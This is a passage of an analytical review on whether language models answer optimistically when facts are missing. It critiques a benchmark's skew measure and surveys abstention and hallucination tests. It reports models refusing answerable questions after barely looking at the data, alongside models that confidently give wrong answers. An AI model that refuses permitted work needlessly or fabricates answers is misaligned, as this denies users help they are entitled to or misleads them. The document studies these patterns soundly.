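These incentives can explain why a model gives a definite answer to an incomplete case. They don't favour good news, because when answers are marked only right or wrong, a wrong diagnosis of cancer gets the same score as a wrong all-clear.

Grading by accuracy can still produce optimistic answers where good outcomes are common. In the clinic with the lost test result, 10% of patients were ill. A model that must label such a patient "ill" or "well" averages 0.9 points for "well" and 0.1 for "ill", so it maximizes its score by calling everyone well. A penalty for errors doesn't necessarily change this. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and "well" still averages 0.9 − (0.1 × 3) = 0.6, more than the zero for "I don't know". Yet the right decision was to refer the patient, because missing the disease was 20 times as bad as a needless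 referral. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring treats all errors alike. To reward caution in the clinic, an examiner would have to penalize a wrong "well" more than a wrong "ill".

In a clinic where most patients were ill, grading by accuracy would favor guessing that a patient is ill, and a judge who fills in the likelier test result would lean the same way. Grading by accuracy therefore can't explain reassuring answers when the bad outcome is more likely.

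## Whether models lean towards good outcomes

Apart from the effects of grading, a model might rate good outcomes as more likely than the evidence supports, even where bad ones are common. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for this tendency in 16 models from eight developers and labelled 14 of them optimistic, but the measure they used can't distinguish optimism from pessimism.

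### One outcome, two questions

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, small businesses, work projects, health habits, public policy and everyday life. In one, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material for a final exam, but still finds some topics unfamiliar. One prompt asks for the chance that the student passes, and a separate prompt asks for the chance that the student doesn't. The scenarios give no success rates, so a model has to estimate them. The researchers put each question to each model five to ten times and calculated

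Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

with both estimates in per cent. They call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. The 14 "optimistic" models ranged from +4.2 (Gemini Pro 3.1) to +16.6 (GLM-4.7-flash). The only two "pessimistic" ones came from Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. A model's score varied little between languages, and its sign stayed the same when the researchers changed the temperature or the level of detail in the instructions.

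The researchers also asked 15 control questions that stated the odds, such as whether a graduate programme that accepts 25% of applicants will accept a particular applicant. Every model repeated the stated figure, so the average offset was zero. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the distortion appears only when a model has to come up with its own probability.

If Skew measured optimism, this would strongly support the popular claim, because the lean would appear only when the key fact was missing. The comparison still wouldn't be clean, because the control questions covered different topics, such as dice, playing cards and admission rates. The researchers describe a version that adds a vague hint or an exact rate to the same scenario, but they don't report its results separately.

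### What Skew measures

The formula is the same as

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

It is the amount by which the two estimates miss adding up to 100. Swapping them makes no difference to the total, so Skew can't register which outcome a model favours. Suppose the student really has a 60% chance of passing, and six judges each answer both questions:

| Judge | Pass | Fail | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
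| Accurate | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Leans towards good news | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Leans towards bad news | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Raises whichever outcome the question names | 70 | 50 | +20 |
| The same two estimates, swapped | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Lowers whichever outcome the question names | 50 | 30 | −20 |

The second judge is an optimist in the ordinary sense but scores zero. The fifth thinks failure is more likely than success but gets the same "optimistic" score as the fourth.

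This holds generally. Let *p* be the true chance of success, *d* a judge's lean towards good news, and *a* the amount the judge adds to whichever outcome the question names. The estimates are then

P(success) = *p* + *d* + *a*

P(failure) = (100 − *p*) − *d* + *a*.

Adding them and subtracting 100 leaves 2*a*. The lean towards good news cancels out.

Cho and Koshiyama open with the example of a model that puts a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. The model's Skew is −15, so it counts as pessimistic, though hardly any founder would consider that forecast pessimistic.

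A non-zero Skew is still a fault, since the two estimates can't both be right. It can also make a model sound optimistic. Someone who asks "Will my shop make money?" sees only the estimate for success. If a model gives too high a probability to whatever it is asked about, and people mostly ask about what they hope for, they will mostly get answers that are too favourable. The same model would give a patient who asks "Is this cancer?" an answer that is too alarming.

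### The two estimates separately

An appendix to the paper gives six models' average estimates of success and failure from a smaller run of the experiment. These estimates are more informative than Skew. Each model in effect estimates success twice, once directly and once as 100 minus its estimate of failure. The last column below averages the two, which cancels any tendency to raise or lower both the success and failure estimates.

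| Model | Label | Success | Failure | Balanced estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Optimistic | 57.3 | 55.8 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | Optimistic | 54.2 | 55.5 | 49 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Optimistic | 53.8 | 51.2 | 51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Optimistic | 49.8 | 56.4 | 47 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Optimistic | 48.1 | 55.6 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Pessimistic | 43.4 | 48.9 | 47 |

Three of the five "optimistic" models gave higher answers on average for failure than for success. The balanced estimate, which removes a model's general tendency to answer high or low, is about the same for Haiku and Gemini Pro as for Sonnet, the "pessimistic" model. The six models differ by about 21 points on Skew but only about 5 on the balanced estimate, so most of the difference between them comes from how high they answer, whichever outcome the question names.

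Cho and Koshiyama accept part of this. They describe GPT-5.4-mini as inflating both estimates rather than leaning towards good news. But they also say that Sonnet underestimates opportunities because its average for success is below 50. That would follow only if about half of the 60 outcomes would really happen, which nobody knows because the scenarios are invented. All six models would be too optimistic if the true average were 40% and too pessimistic if it were 60%, so the direction of their error can't be scored without a known answer.

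The flaw affects some of the paper's other results too. To test whether a warning would help, the researchers told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, which they interpreted as removing about a third of its bias. But a model that corrected properly would lower its estimates of success and raise its estimates of failure by the same amount, leaving its Skew unchanged.

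In a pilot, seven models gave recommendations instead of probabilities for ten scenarios. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly it would recommend an action, such as approving a plan for bicycle lanes, and separately rated the alternative, such as further study. Six of the seven had a negative Skew, and Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models become cautious when they give advice. Llama 3.3 scored −69.6, so its two ratings added up to only about 30 on average. Such low ratings for both options suggest a reluctance to recommend anything. The published scores don't show which rating was higher, so it isn't clear whether the models preferred the safer course.

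In a more direct test of how models use information, Cho and Koshiyama gave five models a series of cases in which the evidence for an outcome grew steadily stronger or weaker. The models' estimates should have moved steadily in the same direction, but in English, between 28% and 33% of the comparisons went the wrong way. An evaluator who removes facts one at a time should therefore expect estimates to move a good deal for reasons unrelated to optimism or caution.

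### What post-training changes

One experiment in the paper compares models before and after post-training. The two models in each pair share the same design and the same training on text, so differences between them should come from post-training. The table shows the average sum of the success and failure estimates for the two model families with several pairs. A consistent model's estimates would add up to 100.

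| Model | Total before post-training | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 114.6 | 109.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 87.6 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100.4 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 116.1 | 102.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 116.1 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.3 | 107.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.6 | 118.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 101.9 | 121.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.9 | 112.2 |

The total fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. Cho and Koshiyama take this to mean that post-training sets the direction of a model's bias, with Qwen's version reducing optimism and Llama's increasing it. The opposite shifts look real, although the two larger Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time before post-training. But the paper doesn't give separate success and failure averages for these pairs, so the shifts could have little to do with good news. This is clearest in the smallest Llama model, which post-training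 changed from deeply pessimistic to optimistic by the paper's measure. The table shows only that the model's two estimates added up to far too little before post-training and slightly too much afterwards, which is an improvement.

The researchers suggest that post-training is the cause, but they haven't tested this. Llama's post-training emphasizes helpfulness, while Qwen's emphasizes truthfulness. A model trained to be helpful might well agree with whatever possibility it is asked about, which would raise both of its estimates even if the model weren't optimistic.

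### Do models just agree with the question?

People tend to agree with survey statements whatever they contain, which psychologists call *acquiescence bias*. The evidence is mixed on whether this bias explains a positive Skew in models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) put the same questions, mostly about legal texts, to five models in several forms. A neutral version offered two options, while another asked whether the first option was right, yes or no. A model with this bias would choose the first option more often in the yes/no version. In English, all five models chose it less often. Four of the five also said "no" more often when asked whether they *disagreed*, so the models generally leaned towards the word "no" rather than towards disagreement.

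Both studies tested Llama 3.3-70B. In Braun's study, it chose the first option 1,768 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version but answered "yes" to it only 1,263 times. In Cho and Koshiyama's study, its estimates of success and failure added up to about 113%. A general habit of saying yes can't explain both results, though the model may behave differently when it gives a one-word verdict on a legal text than when it estimates the chance of a future outcome. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

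Models give inconsistent probability estimates even when no outcome is good or bad. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), models judged which of three labels applied to an item. When Qwen3.8-27B stated probabilities for a label and for its negation, their sum differed from 100% by about 12 percentage points on average. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) used dice rolls. When a Gemma model considered an event and its opposite in the same prompt, and could reason first, its two estimates nearly always added up to 100%. They were also closer to the true probabilities than when the model judged each event separately.

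*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures the same fault in money. If a model puts one outcome at 60% and its opposite at 55%, someone could sell $1 bets on both at those prices, collect $1.15 and pay out $1 whatever happens. For GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models labelled optimistic, such profits shrank when each question covered both an event and its opposite, and nearly vanished when the model was given the whole set of related events together. Averaging repeated answers didn't have that effect, so chance variation isn't the main cause.

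Asking for the chances of success and failure together is an easy way to get estimates that add up to 100% from some models. The estimates can still be too optimistic, since 70% for success and 30% for failure add up to 100% even when the true chances are 60% and 40%.

### Wishful thinking on request

Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025), in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, tested whether models overestimate the chance of outcomes that someone wants. They told models how likely an outcome was, for example that it happened in 50% of 100 simulations, and then varied only how much someone wanted it to happen. The stated probability is the right answer, so an estimate that rises with desire is wishful. The scenarios involved balls drawn from an urn, hurricanes, American football and Quidditch, the fictional sport from Harry Potter.

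Without role-play, the four models tested, all from early 2025, kept to the stated odds. When the researchers asked them to play a character, two became clearly wishful, but only in the sports scenarios. Playing a football supporter, Claude Sonnet 3.7 put a stated 50% chance at 66.5% when the character badly wanted the result and at 40% when the character dreaded it. DeepSeek V3 had a wider gap, putting a stated 75% chance at 82.5% for a result its character badly wanted and at 26% for one its character dreaded.

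The models showed no wishful thinking on the urn problems, so the researchers tried to induce it. They expanded the set to ten models, told them to consider human biases and added, "You feel really hopeful about the outcome." Three models then gave clearly higher estimates for desirable draws than for undesirable ones. When the stated chance was 50%, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 61.5% and 38.5% respectively.

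These results suggest that the models could imitate a hopeful person but didn't reason like one by default. This is evidence against the idea that language models absorb all of people's wishful thinking from their training text. The results are weaker evidence about how models handle missing information, because every prompt stated the probability and a model only had to repeat it. Cho and Koshiyama's control questions also showed that models are good at repeating stated probabilities. A harder test would leave the probability out but still have a right answer to compare with the model's.

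### Cautious about unknown odds

Models seem far from optimistic in another kind of experiment. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave small open models a simple version of Ellsberg's problem. One urn holds 25 red balls and 25 black ones, and another holds 50 balls, "red/black ratio unspecified". Drawing a red ball from the chosen urn wins $30. Most of the models chose the urn with the known ratio nearly every time, much more often than people typically do. One version of Olmo 3 seemed indifferent, but its choices mostly depended on the order in which the prompt listed the options.

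Older and larger models behaved the same way. Bini, Cong and colleagues (*Behavioral Economics of AI*, 2025) posed Ellsberg's problem 100 times each to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, and all four showed ambiguity aversion every time. The problem is famous, so these models may have learned the usual human answer from their training text. Most of the models did well on ten questions about beliefs, such as how far to trust a small sample. Gemini's answers were mostly rational on all ten, GPT-4's and Claude's on eight, and Llama's on five.

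A model can choose the urn with known odds every time and still prefer it only slightly. Both of Tak and colleagues' urns paid the same prize, so a model with no reason to expect more of one colour should value them equally, and even a slight preference for known odds would decide the choice. Raising the prize on the unknown urn until the model switched would measure how much it would give up to avoid unknown odds. Tak and colleagues varied the prize, but by the same amount for both urns.

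The aversion doesn't extend to risk in general. In the same study, a small Qwen model that reasoned before answering switched from a sure sum to a gamble at almost exactly the point where the gamble became worth more on average. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was close to neutral about risk in lotteries with stated odds.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, giving 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. Reasoning models nearly always chose the gamble with the higher average payoff. Conversational models, which developers haven't trained to reason at length, chose it much less reliably. Their choices also changed with the order of the options and with whether the prompt described gains or losses. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical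 reasoning accounts for most of the difference.

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, which is closer to judging with missing information because the models had to infer the odds. All the models' choices moved further from the highest average payoff, and the conversational models' choices moved much further. But their risk-taking didn't shift in a common direction. On a scale where 1 is neutral and higher numbers mean more risk-seeking, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0.93 to 1.57 and GPT-4.1 from 0.79 to 1.53, while DeepSeek's conversational model stayed near 0.85 and the three leading reasoning models ended up at about 1. These figures are rough because they come from only three pairs of gambles, but they don't support the idea that models in general become more or less risk-seeking when they have to infer the odds.

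Attitudes to risk also vary considerably by model and by task. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), five models and 120 people bet on whether a coin was in a red box or a blue one, knowing how many of the ten boxes were red. People staked about a quarter of their points when the split was close to even and much more when it was lopsided. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked about 90% whatever the split, and Gemini 1.5 Pro usually staked less than 30%. Betting heavily on the likelier colour gives the best average return, so the big bets weren't necessarily optimistic. GPT-4o, which had looked risk-neutral in lotteries, was slightly risk-averse here.

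Models' stated attitudes to risk can also differ from their choices. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models expressed far more concern than people about risks to health and morality, but often showed less concern than people when asked whether they would take such risks.

### The urn announces its gap

A model that avoids the unknown urn may still assume a normal troponin result for the man with chest pain. The urn prompt describes the ratio as unspecified and puts a fully described urn next to it, so a model doesn't have to notice the gap itself. The man's record doesn't mention the test that nobody copied over, so a model has to notice that the result is missing before it can be cautious about it. The experiments on incomplete questions showed that models often overlook missing facts.

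Caution also has no downside in the urn task, because the known urn pays just as much, whereas keeping the man in hospital costs money and takes up a bed. The task asks for a choice rather than an estimate, so it doesn't show what a model believes about the unknown urn.

Suppose a prompt described only the second urn, as "50 balls; win $30 if red is drawn", and asked what the bet was worth. A model that answered $15 would have silently assumed that half the balls were red. None of these studies removed the announcement, so they don't show whether the same models would have noticed the gap. Even if the models had missed it and assumed an even split, that assumption is neutral, so the experiment wouldn't show whether a model fills gaps favourably in cases about patients or borrowers.

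## Which current models answer and which decline

ArcticAbstain, a test from October 2026, lists "I abstain from answering" among the options for every question but, unlike the urn problem, doesn't state when a fact is missing. Models have to decide when to abstain, and they differ greatly in how often they do.

### Taking away the right answer

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on 194 findings from published Arctic research. Language models wrote the questions and made up wrong answers by changing a number, a place or the direction of a trend. A separate automated check kept a wrong answer only if the original paper contradicted it.

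Each question has five options. One version has the right answer, three wrong answers and the option to abstain. The other replaces the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so only abstaining earns credit. Eight models answered both versions three times. The last column of the table was calculated from the published totals and is accurate to about a percentage point.

| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer absent | Accuracy when it answered, right answer present |
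|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

("ChatGPT Astra" is presumably OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.)

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The rise was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Fable 5.1. A program that always abstained would get half the responses right. Astra got 54% right, and the other seven models got between 27% and 46%.

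Wilcox and colleagues count any abstention as false if the right answer was on the list, which is a little harsh because the questions were hard. The two GPT-5.6 models almost always answered and were right only 52% to 58% of the time. A model that could answer no more of the questions than they could, and declined the rest, would have a "false" abstention rate of over 40%. Many of Astra's abstentions may have been on questions it couldn't answer, since it was right on 92% of those it did answer.

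But Astra did badly when the right answer wasn't among the options. Out of every 100 questions with the right answer present, it got about 34 right and 3 wrong, and abstained on 63. Without the right answer, it got 26 wrong and abstained on 74. So about a third of its right answers turned into abstentions, and the rest turned into wrong answers. Perhaps it was picking the option that best fit the information it had, which works only if the right answer is there.

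The models in Afrasyab's medical exam did much better on the same trick, choosing a wrong answer only 6% to 18% of the time. They were stronger in the subject, and the correct option was "None of the other answers is correct." A model can reach that answer by ruling out the others, whereas "I abstain from answering" may look like giving up.

ArcticAbstain is only indirect evidence of how models handle missing information. It tests what they do when the correct answer is missing from the options, rather than when the question lacks a fact needed to answer it. A scientist who knew the paper could still have answered without any options. No expert reviewed the questions, so some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible.

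### Willingness and sensitivity

Astra's 74% is less impressive when compared with the 63% beside it. A model can abstain when an answer is missing either because it detects that the answer is missing or because it abstains often in general. *Signal detection theory* separates these two explanations.

Suppose each question produces some amount of doubt in the model, and the model abstains when the doubt passes a cut-off. Questions without a right answer should produce more doubt on average. If the doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for both versions of the test, the distance between the centres of the two curves measures the model's *sensitivity*, its ability to tell the versions apart. The position of the cut-off reflects its willingness to decline. Sensitivity, usually written *d′*, is

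*d′* = *z*(correct abstention rate) − *z*(false abstention rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For Astra this gives

*d′* = *z*(74.1%) − *z*(63.0%) = 0.646 − 0.332 ≈ 0.31.

A score of zero would mean that the model couldn't tell the two versions apart. A model that declined 84% of questions without a right answer and 16% of those with one would score 2. At a score of 0.31, even the best possible cut-off would classify only about 56% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Astra's actual cut-off comes within a percentage point of that limit, so making it decline more or less often would hardly help.

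Gemini 3.8 Flash has a sensitivity score of 0.26, almost the same as Astra's, but the two models differ greatly in how readily they abstain. When the right answer was present, Astra abstained ten times as often as Gemini. If Astra had abstained as rarely as Gemini on those questions, the formula predicts that it would have abstained on about 11% of the questions without a right answer, close to Gemini's actual rate of 10.3%.

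When Nguyen and colleagues made open models more inclined to abstain, false commitments fell and false abstentions rose by the same amount. By this formula, sensitivity was about 1.0 before and after, so the change mainly moved the cut-off for answering. The strict ratings of clinical trials had a similar weakness, because a model could rate many trials as high risk without correctly identifying which ones were.

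The formula is unreliable for models that almost never abstain. It gives GPT-5.6 Sol a sensitivity above 0.8, the highest it gives any of the eight models, but that value is based on only about 13 abstentions in more than 1,100 responses. Two more false abstentions would lower it to about 0.5. The formula gives no finite value for GPT-5.6 Terra, which never falsely abstained.

### Declining before looking

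In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested twelve AI agents on a task closer to real work. The agents received decades of raw satellite data for 56 places and answered questions about how the land had changed. 73 *recognition* questions asked what was on the ground or what had happened there, such as whether a forest had burned. Another 153 asked for quantities that a formula could derive from the data. For the remaining 12, the satellites had made too few clear observations to support any conclusion. Agents could answer "insufficient evidence" to any question, but this was correct only for those 12.

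The table shows seven of the models. Each answered every question three times.

| Model | Declined recognition questions | Declined questions with too little evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42.9% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.8% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.0% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 4.6% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.2% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 14% |

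Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol declined nearly every time evidence was missing and rarely declined otherwise. By the formula above, their sensitivity is about 3.6. The comparison with ArcticAbstain is loose, because here the answerable and unanswerable questions were about different things, and an agent could discover that evidence was missing by counting usable images. Still, the evidence really was missing, and ten of the twelve models declined at least 83% of the time in those cases.

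The three models at the top of the table were cautious in a less useful way. They typically made only two or three tool calls, such as running a piece of code, before declining a recognition question, and rarely looked at an image. Before answering one, they typically made five to ten calls. Stopping so early is harder to defend than skipping the images, because the leading models gave almost the same answers without the image viewer.

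Many of the declined questions were answerable. GPT-6 Astra declined 25 recognition questions on all three attempts, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of them correctly on all three of its attempts.

But declining so often also kept Astra from making many mistakes. For 41 of the recognition questions, the agent had to map the change from the imagery itself. Astra declined these 58.5% of the time and was right in 98% of the answers it gave. GPT-6 Sol declined 8.1% of the time and was right in 78% of its answers. Per 100 attempts, that is about 41 right and 1 wrong for Astra, and 72 right and 20 wrong for GPT-6 Sol. If a right answer earns one point, Astra scores higher once a wrong answer loses more than about 1.6 points. Someone deciding where to send a fire crew might prefer Astra, but GPT-6 Sol would be better for drawing up a rough list of sites to check by hand.

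Zhang and colleagues also gave the models only the question and the location, without satellite data. Astra answered 63.5% of the recognition questions correctly this way, so it declined at most 36.5% of them. With all the data, it declined 38.8%. Removing the data therefore didn't make Astra more likely to decline. It may assume that a question with data calls for proof, while the same question without data calls for a best guess.

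### Questions answered from memory

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Scoring by accuracy alone favours guessing, so *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced an index that penalises models for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. The current version of the test has 3,000 questions, none of them multiple-choice, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

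The company also publishes a *hallucination rate*, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. A model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate can come from declining often. On the current version, two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

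Hallucination rates have recently fallen for OpenAI's models and risen for Anthropic's. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol's rate at 92% and GPT-6 Astra's at 51%. Astra's accuracy also rose by 4 points, so the drop didn't come only from declining more questions. Claude Opus 5 answers more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did, and The Decoder reports that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

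Claude Fable 5.1 is also more willing to answer than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and its hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers rose from about 22% to 24% of all questions. So Fable 5.1 gave about one extra wrong answer for each extra right answer, and its index score stayed level. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions, gives more right and more wrong answers, and has a slightly lower net score.

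Some models behave similarly across tests. Gemini 3 Flash, which never declined an answerable question in EarthRecord, had a hallucination rate of 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever declined in ArcticAbstain either. But Fable 5.1 left only 6.6% of the AA-Omniscience questions unattempted, while abstaining on 36.1% of the ArcticAbstain questions whose options included a right answer. The subjects and settings differed, so the cause is uncertain, but listing "I abstain" as an option could easily explain some of the gap.

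Models also decline for reasons unrelated to missing information. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that make it refuse some scientific questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when the testing company Vals AI counted those refusals as failures. An evaluator who counted them as abstentions could wrongly conclude that the model doubted the evidence.

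### An average that fits no model

On average, the eight models in ArcticAbstain abstained on 25% of the questions that had a right answer, but four abstained on more than a third of these questions and four on less than 7%. A study of only two or three models could therefore have given a very different estimate of how readily language models decline, depending on which models it included.

A model's developer and product name are both poor guides to how often it declines. The highest and lowest rates both came from OpenAI models. GPT-6 Sol declined 4.6% of EarthRecord's recognition questions and GPT-6.1 Sol declined 29.7%, so someone who used both versions might complain that one answers too readily and the other declines too often.

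GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash still answer when they should decline. GPT-6 Astra's bigger problem is refusing unnecessarily. These tests don't show whether the models are optimistic, because none of them recorded whether the wrong answers were good or bad news.

A claim about how willing a model is to decline has to specify the model version and the kind of question. On the same satellite data, GPT-6.1 Sol declined almost 30% of the recognition questions but only 0.4% of the questions it could answer with a formula.

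## How to test for the difference

An evaluator who wanted to test all three parts of the popular claim could follow these steps:

1. Write cases in which removing one named fact changes the right decision, and have specialists confirm that it does.
2. Present each case with several amounts of information, making some gaps random and others informative.
3. Word the questions so that the favourable answer is "yes" in half of them and "no" in the other half.
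4. Give professionals and models the same text, costs, answer options and right to ask questions.
5. Repeat the test under different instructions, to separate what judges do by default from what they are able to do.
6. Record the estimated probability, the decision, any stated assumptions and any questions separately.
7. Calculate a reference answer for every case at every level of information.
8. Run each model several times, and check any LLM judge against experts who don't know who wrote the answers.

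### Facts that change the decision

Clinical scores are a convenient source of cases. CHADS₂, for example, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A previous stroke adds two points, and heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over add one each. A total of 2 or more means high risk. Suppose a 60-year-old has diabetes but neither heart failure nor high blood pressure, and the record doesn't mention strokes. The total is either 1 or 3, so the category depends on whether the patient has had a stroke. If the patient also had high blood pressure, the total would be at least 2, and the patient would be high risk either way.

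Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, built 94 cases this way from 16 scores. They began with complete cases and progressively removed facts. A case became undeterminable when

*S*ₘᵢₙ < *T* ≤ *S*ₘₐₓ,

where *S*ₘᵢₙ and *S*ₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest totals still possible and *T* is the threshold. This is a good rule for finding cases, but a poor one for deciding when a judge should abstain, because it treats a one-in-a-thousand possibility like an even chance. If almost no such patients have had a stroke, acting on the lower total may be right.

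Whether a missing fact matters also depends on what it would have shown. In the imaginary clinic where 10% of patients are ill, a patient with no result should go to hospital and a patient with a negative result should go home, so only removing a negative result changes the decision. If only 2% of patients were ill, a patient with no result should go home. Only removing a positive result would then change the decision, because a positive result would raise the chance of disease to 8.4%, above the 4.8% threshold. An evaluator needs cases from both clinics, because someone who always refers patients without a result, or always sends them home, would look perfect in one of them.

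Deleting text mechanically is less reliable than removing a named fact. Many of Afrasyab's shortened prompts were still answerable. Van Buuren kept only the first part of each passage, and points out that this doesn't remove relevant content evenly. *MedClarify* (2026) takes a more orderly approach by hiding one category of information at a time, such as symptoms, laboratory tests or imaging.

Specialists who aren't taking the test should see the complete and shortened versions of a case separately, and the evaluator should keep the case only if their decisions differ between the two versions. Because these specialists may share the caution that the test is meant to measure, the calculated reference answer should determine what is right, and the specialists should check that the case is realistic.

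Naturally incomplete cases are also common. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, checked 584 published case reports against five clinical calculators. Only 52% of the reports contained enough information to settle the patient's category. For the HEART score, which doctors use for chest pain, only 13% did. But nobody can look up what the missing finding would have been, so these cases are better for checking that a test is realistic than for scoring answers.

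### Gaps with and without a reason

To create random gaps, the evaluator can have a computer choose at random which facts to remove. Vera Zúñiga removed each finding with a probability of 30% from 1,200 invented emergency cases. To create informative gaps, the evaluator removes facts based on their content, such as by hiding missed loan payments more often than clean payment records.

The judge then needs a sentence explaining why information is missing. For example, a branch's scanner might have lost a random third of a loan file's pages, or the applicant might have chosen which documents to send. A judge who gives the same estimate in both cases has ignored the explanation.

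Some files should also mark the missing item as "not available", and others should omit the line. If a model is careful with the marked gaps but careless with the unmarked ones, it has trouble detecting missing information. If it is equally careless with both, making the gap obvious doesn't help.

The wording of the questions needs the same care. Some files should ask for the chance that the applicant repays, and others for the chance that the applicant defaults. In the average estimate of repayment, a habit of raising whatever the question names then cancels out, and a lean towards good news remains. (The measure in *OptimismBench* did the reverse.)

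Finally, the more likely value of the missing fact should be good news in half the files and bad news in the other half. Otherwise, a model that fills in the most likely value will look optimistic.

### Equal terms for people and models

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing people under the same conditions as AI systems, including the instructions, the answer format and the tools. Matching conditions is hard because even the apparent identity of the person asking can change a model's answer. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) presented matched medical cases either as a patient's question or as a doctor's request for a consultation. Five models shared more information with the doctor. On critical actions where safety training conflicted with medical need, the models scored about 13 percentage points lower when the question came from a layperson. If an evaluator gave physicians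 a colleague's referral and gave models a worried patient's message, the results would also include the effect of who was asking.

If judges may ask questions, they need consistent answers. Vera Zúñiga used a program that looked up each answer in the complete file. In a harder version, the program couldn't answer 10% of the questions and answered 5% wrongly. She fixed these failures in advance for each fact in each case, so every system faced the same ones. A loan officer could type questions to the same program. Each question should carry a small charge to reflect the expense of asking in a real bank.

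People remember what they have read, so a professional should see each case at only one level of information. Models can see every version in separate sessions. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*. Their cases had two versions, and they split their experts between two sets of ten descriptions and gave the models all twenty.

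An evaluator can't make the stakes fully equal for the model and the professional. The evaluator can pay a loan officer according to the bank's profit and tell the model it will be scored the same way, but the model doesn't get the money. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, calls for evaluators to publish the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and any important differences from the AI's test. Those details are a sensible minimum for this comparison too.

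Watanabe and colleagues' results show why instructions need to vary. The researchers gave eight models three versions of the prompt. The first asked only for a judgement of "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". The second asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third also encouraged the model to answer "Unable to determine" when it was unsure. The table gives the share of correct answers for three of the models.

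| Model | Kind of case | Plain | With reasoning | With reasoning and encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Undeterminable | 11% | 57% | 57% |
| | Incomplete but determinable | 85% | 81% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Undeterminable | 57% | 60% | 77% |
| | Incomplete but determinable | 93% | 100% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Undeterminable | 64% | 73% | 86% |
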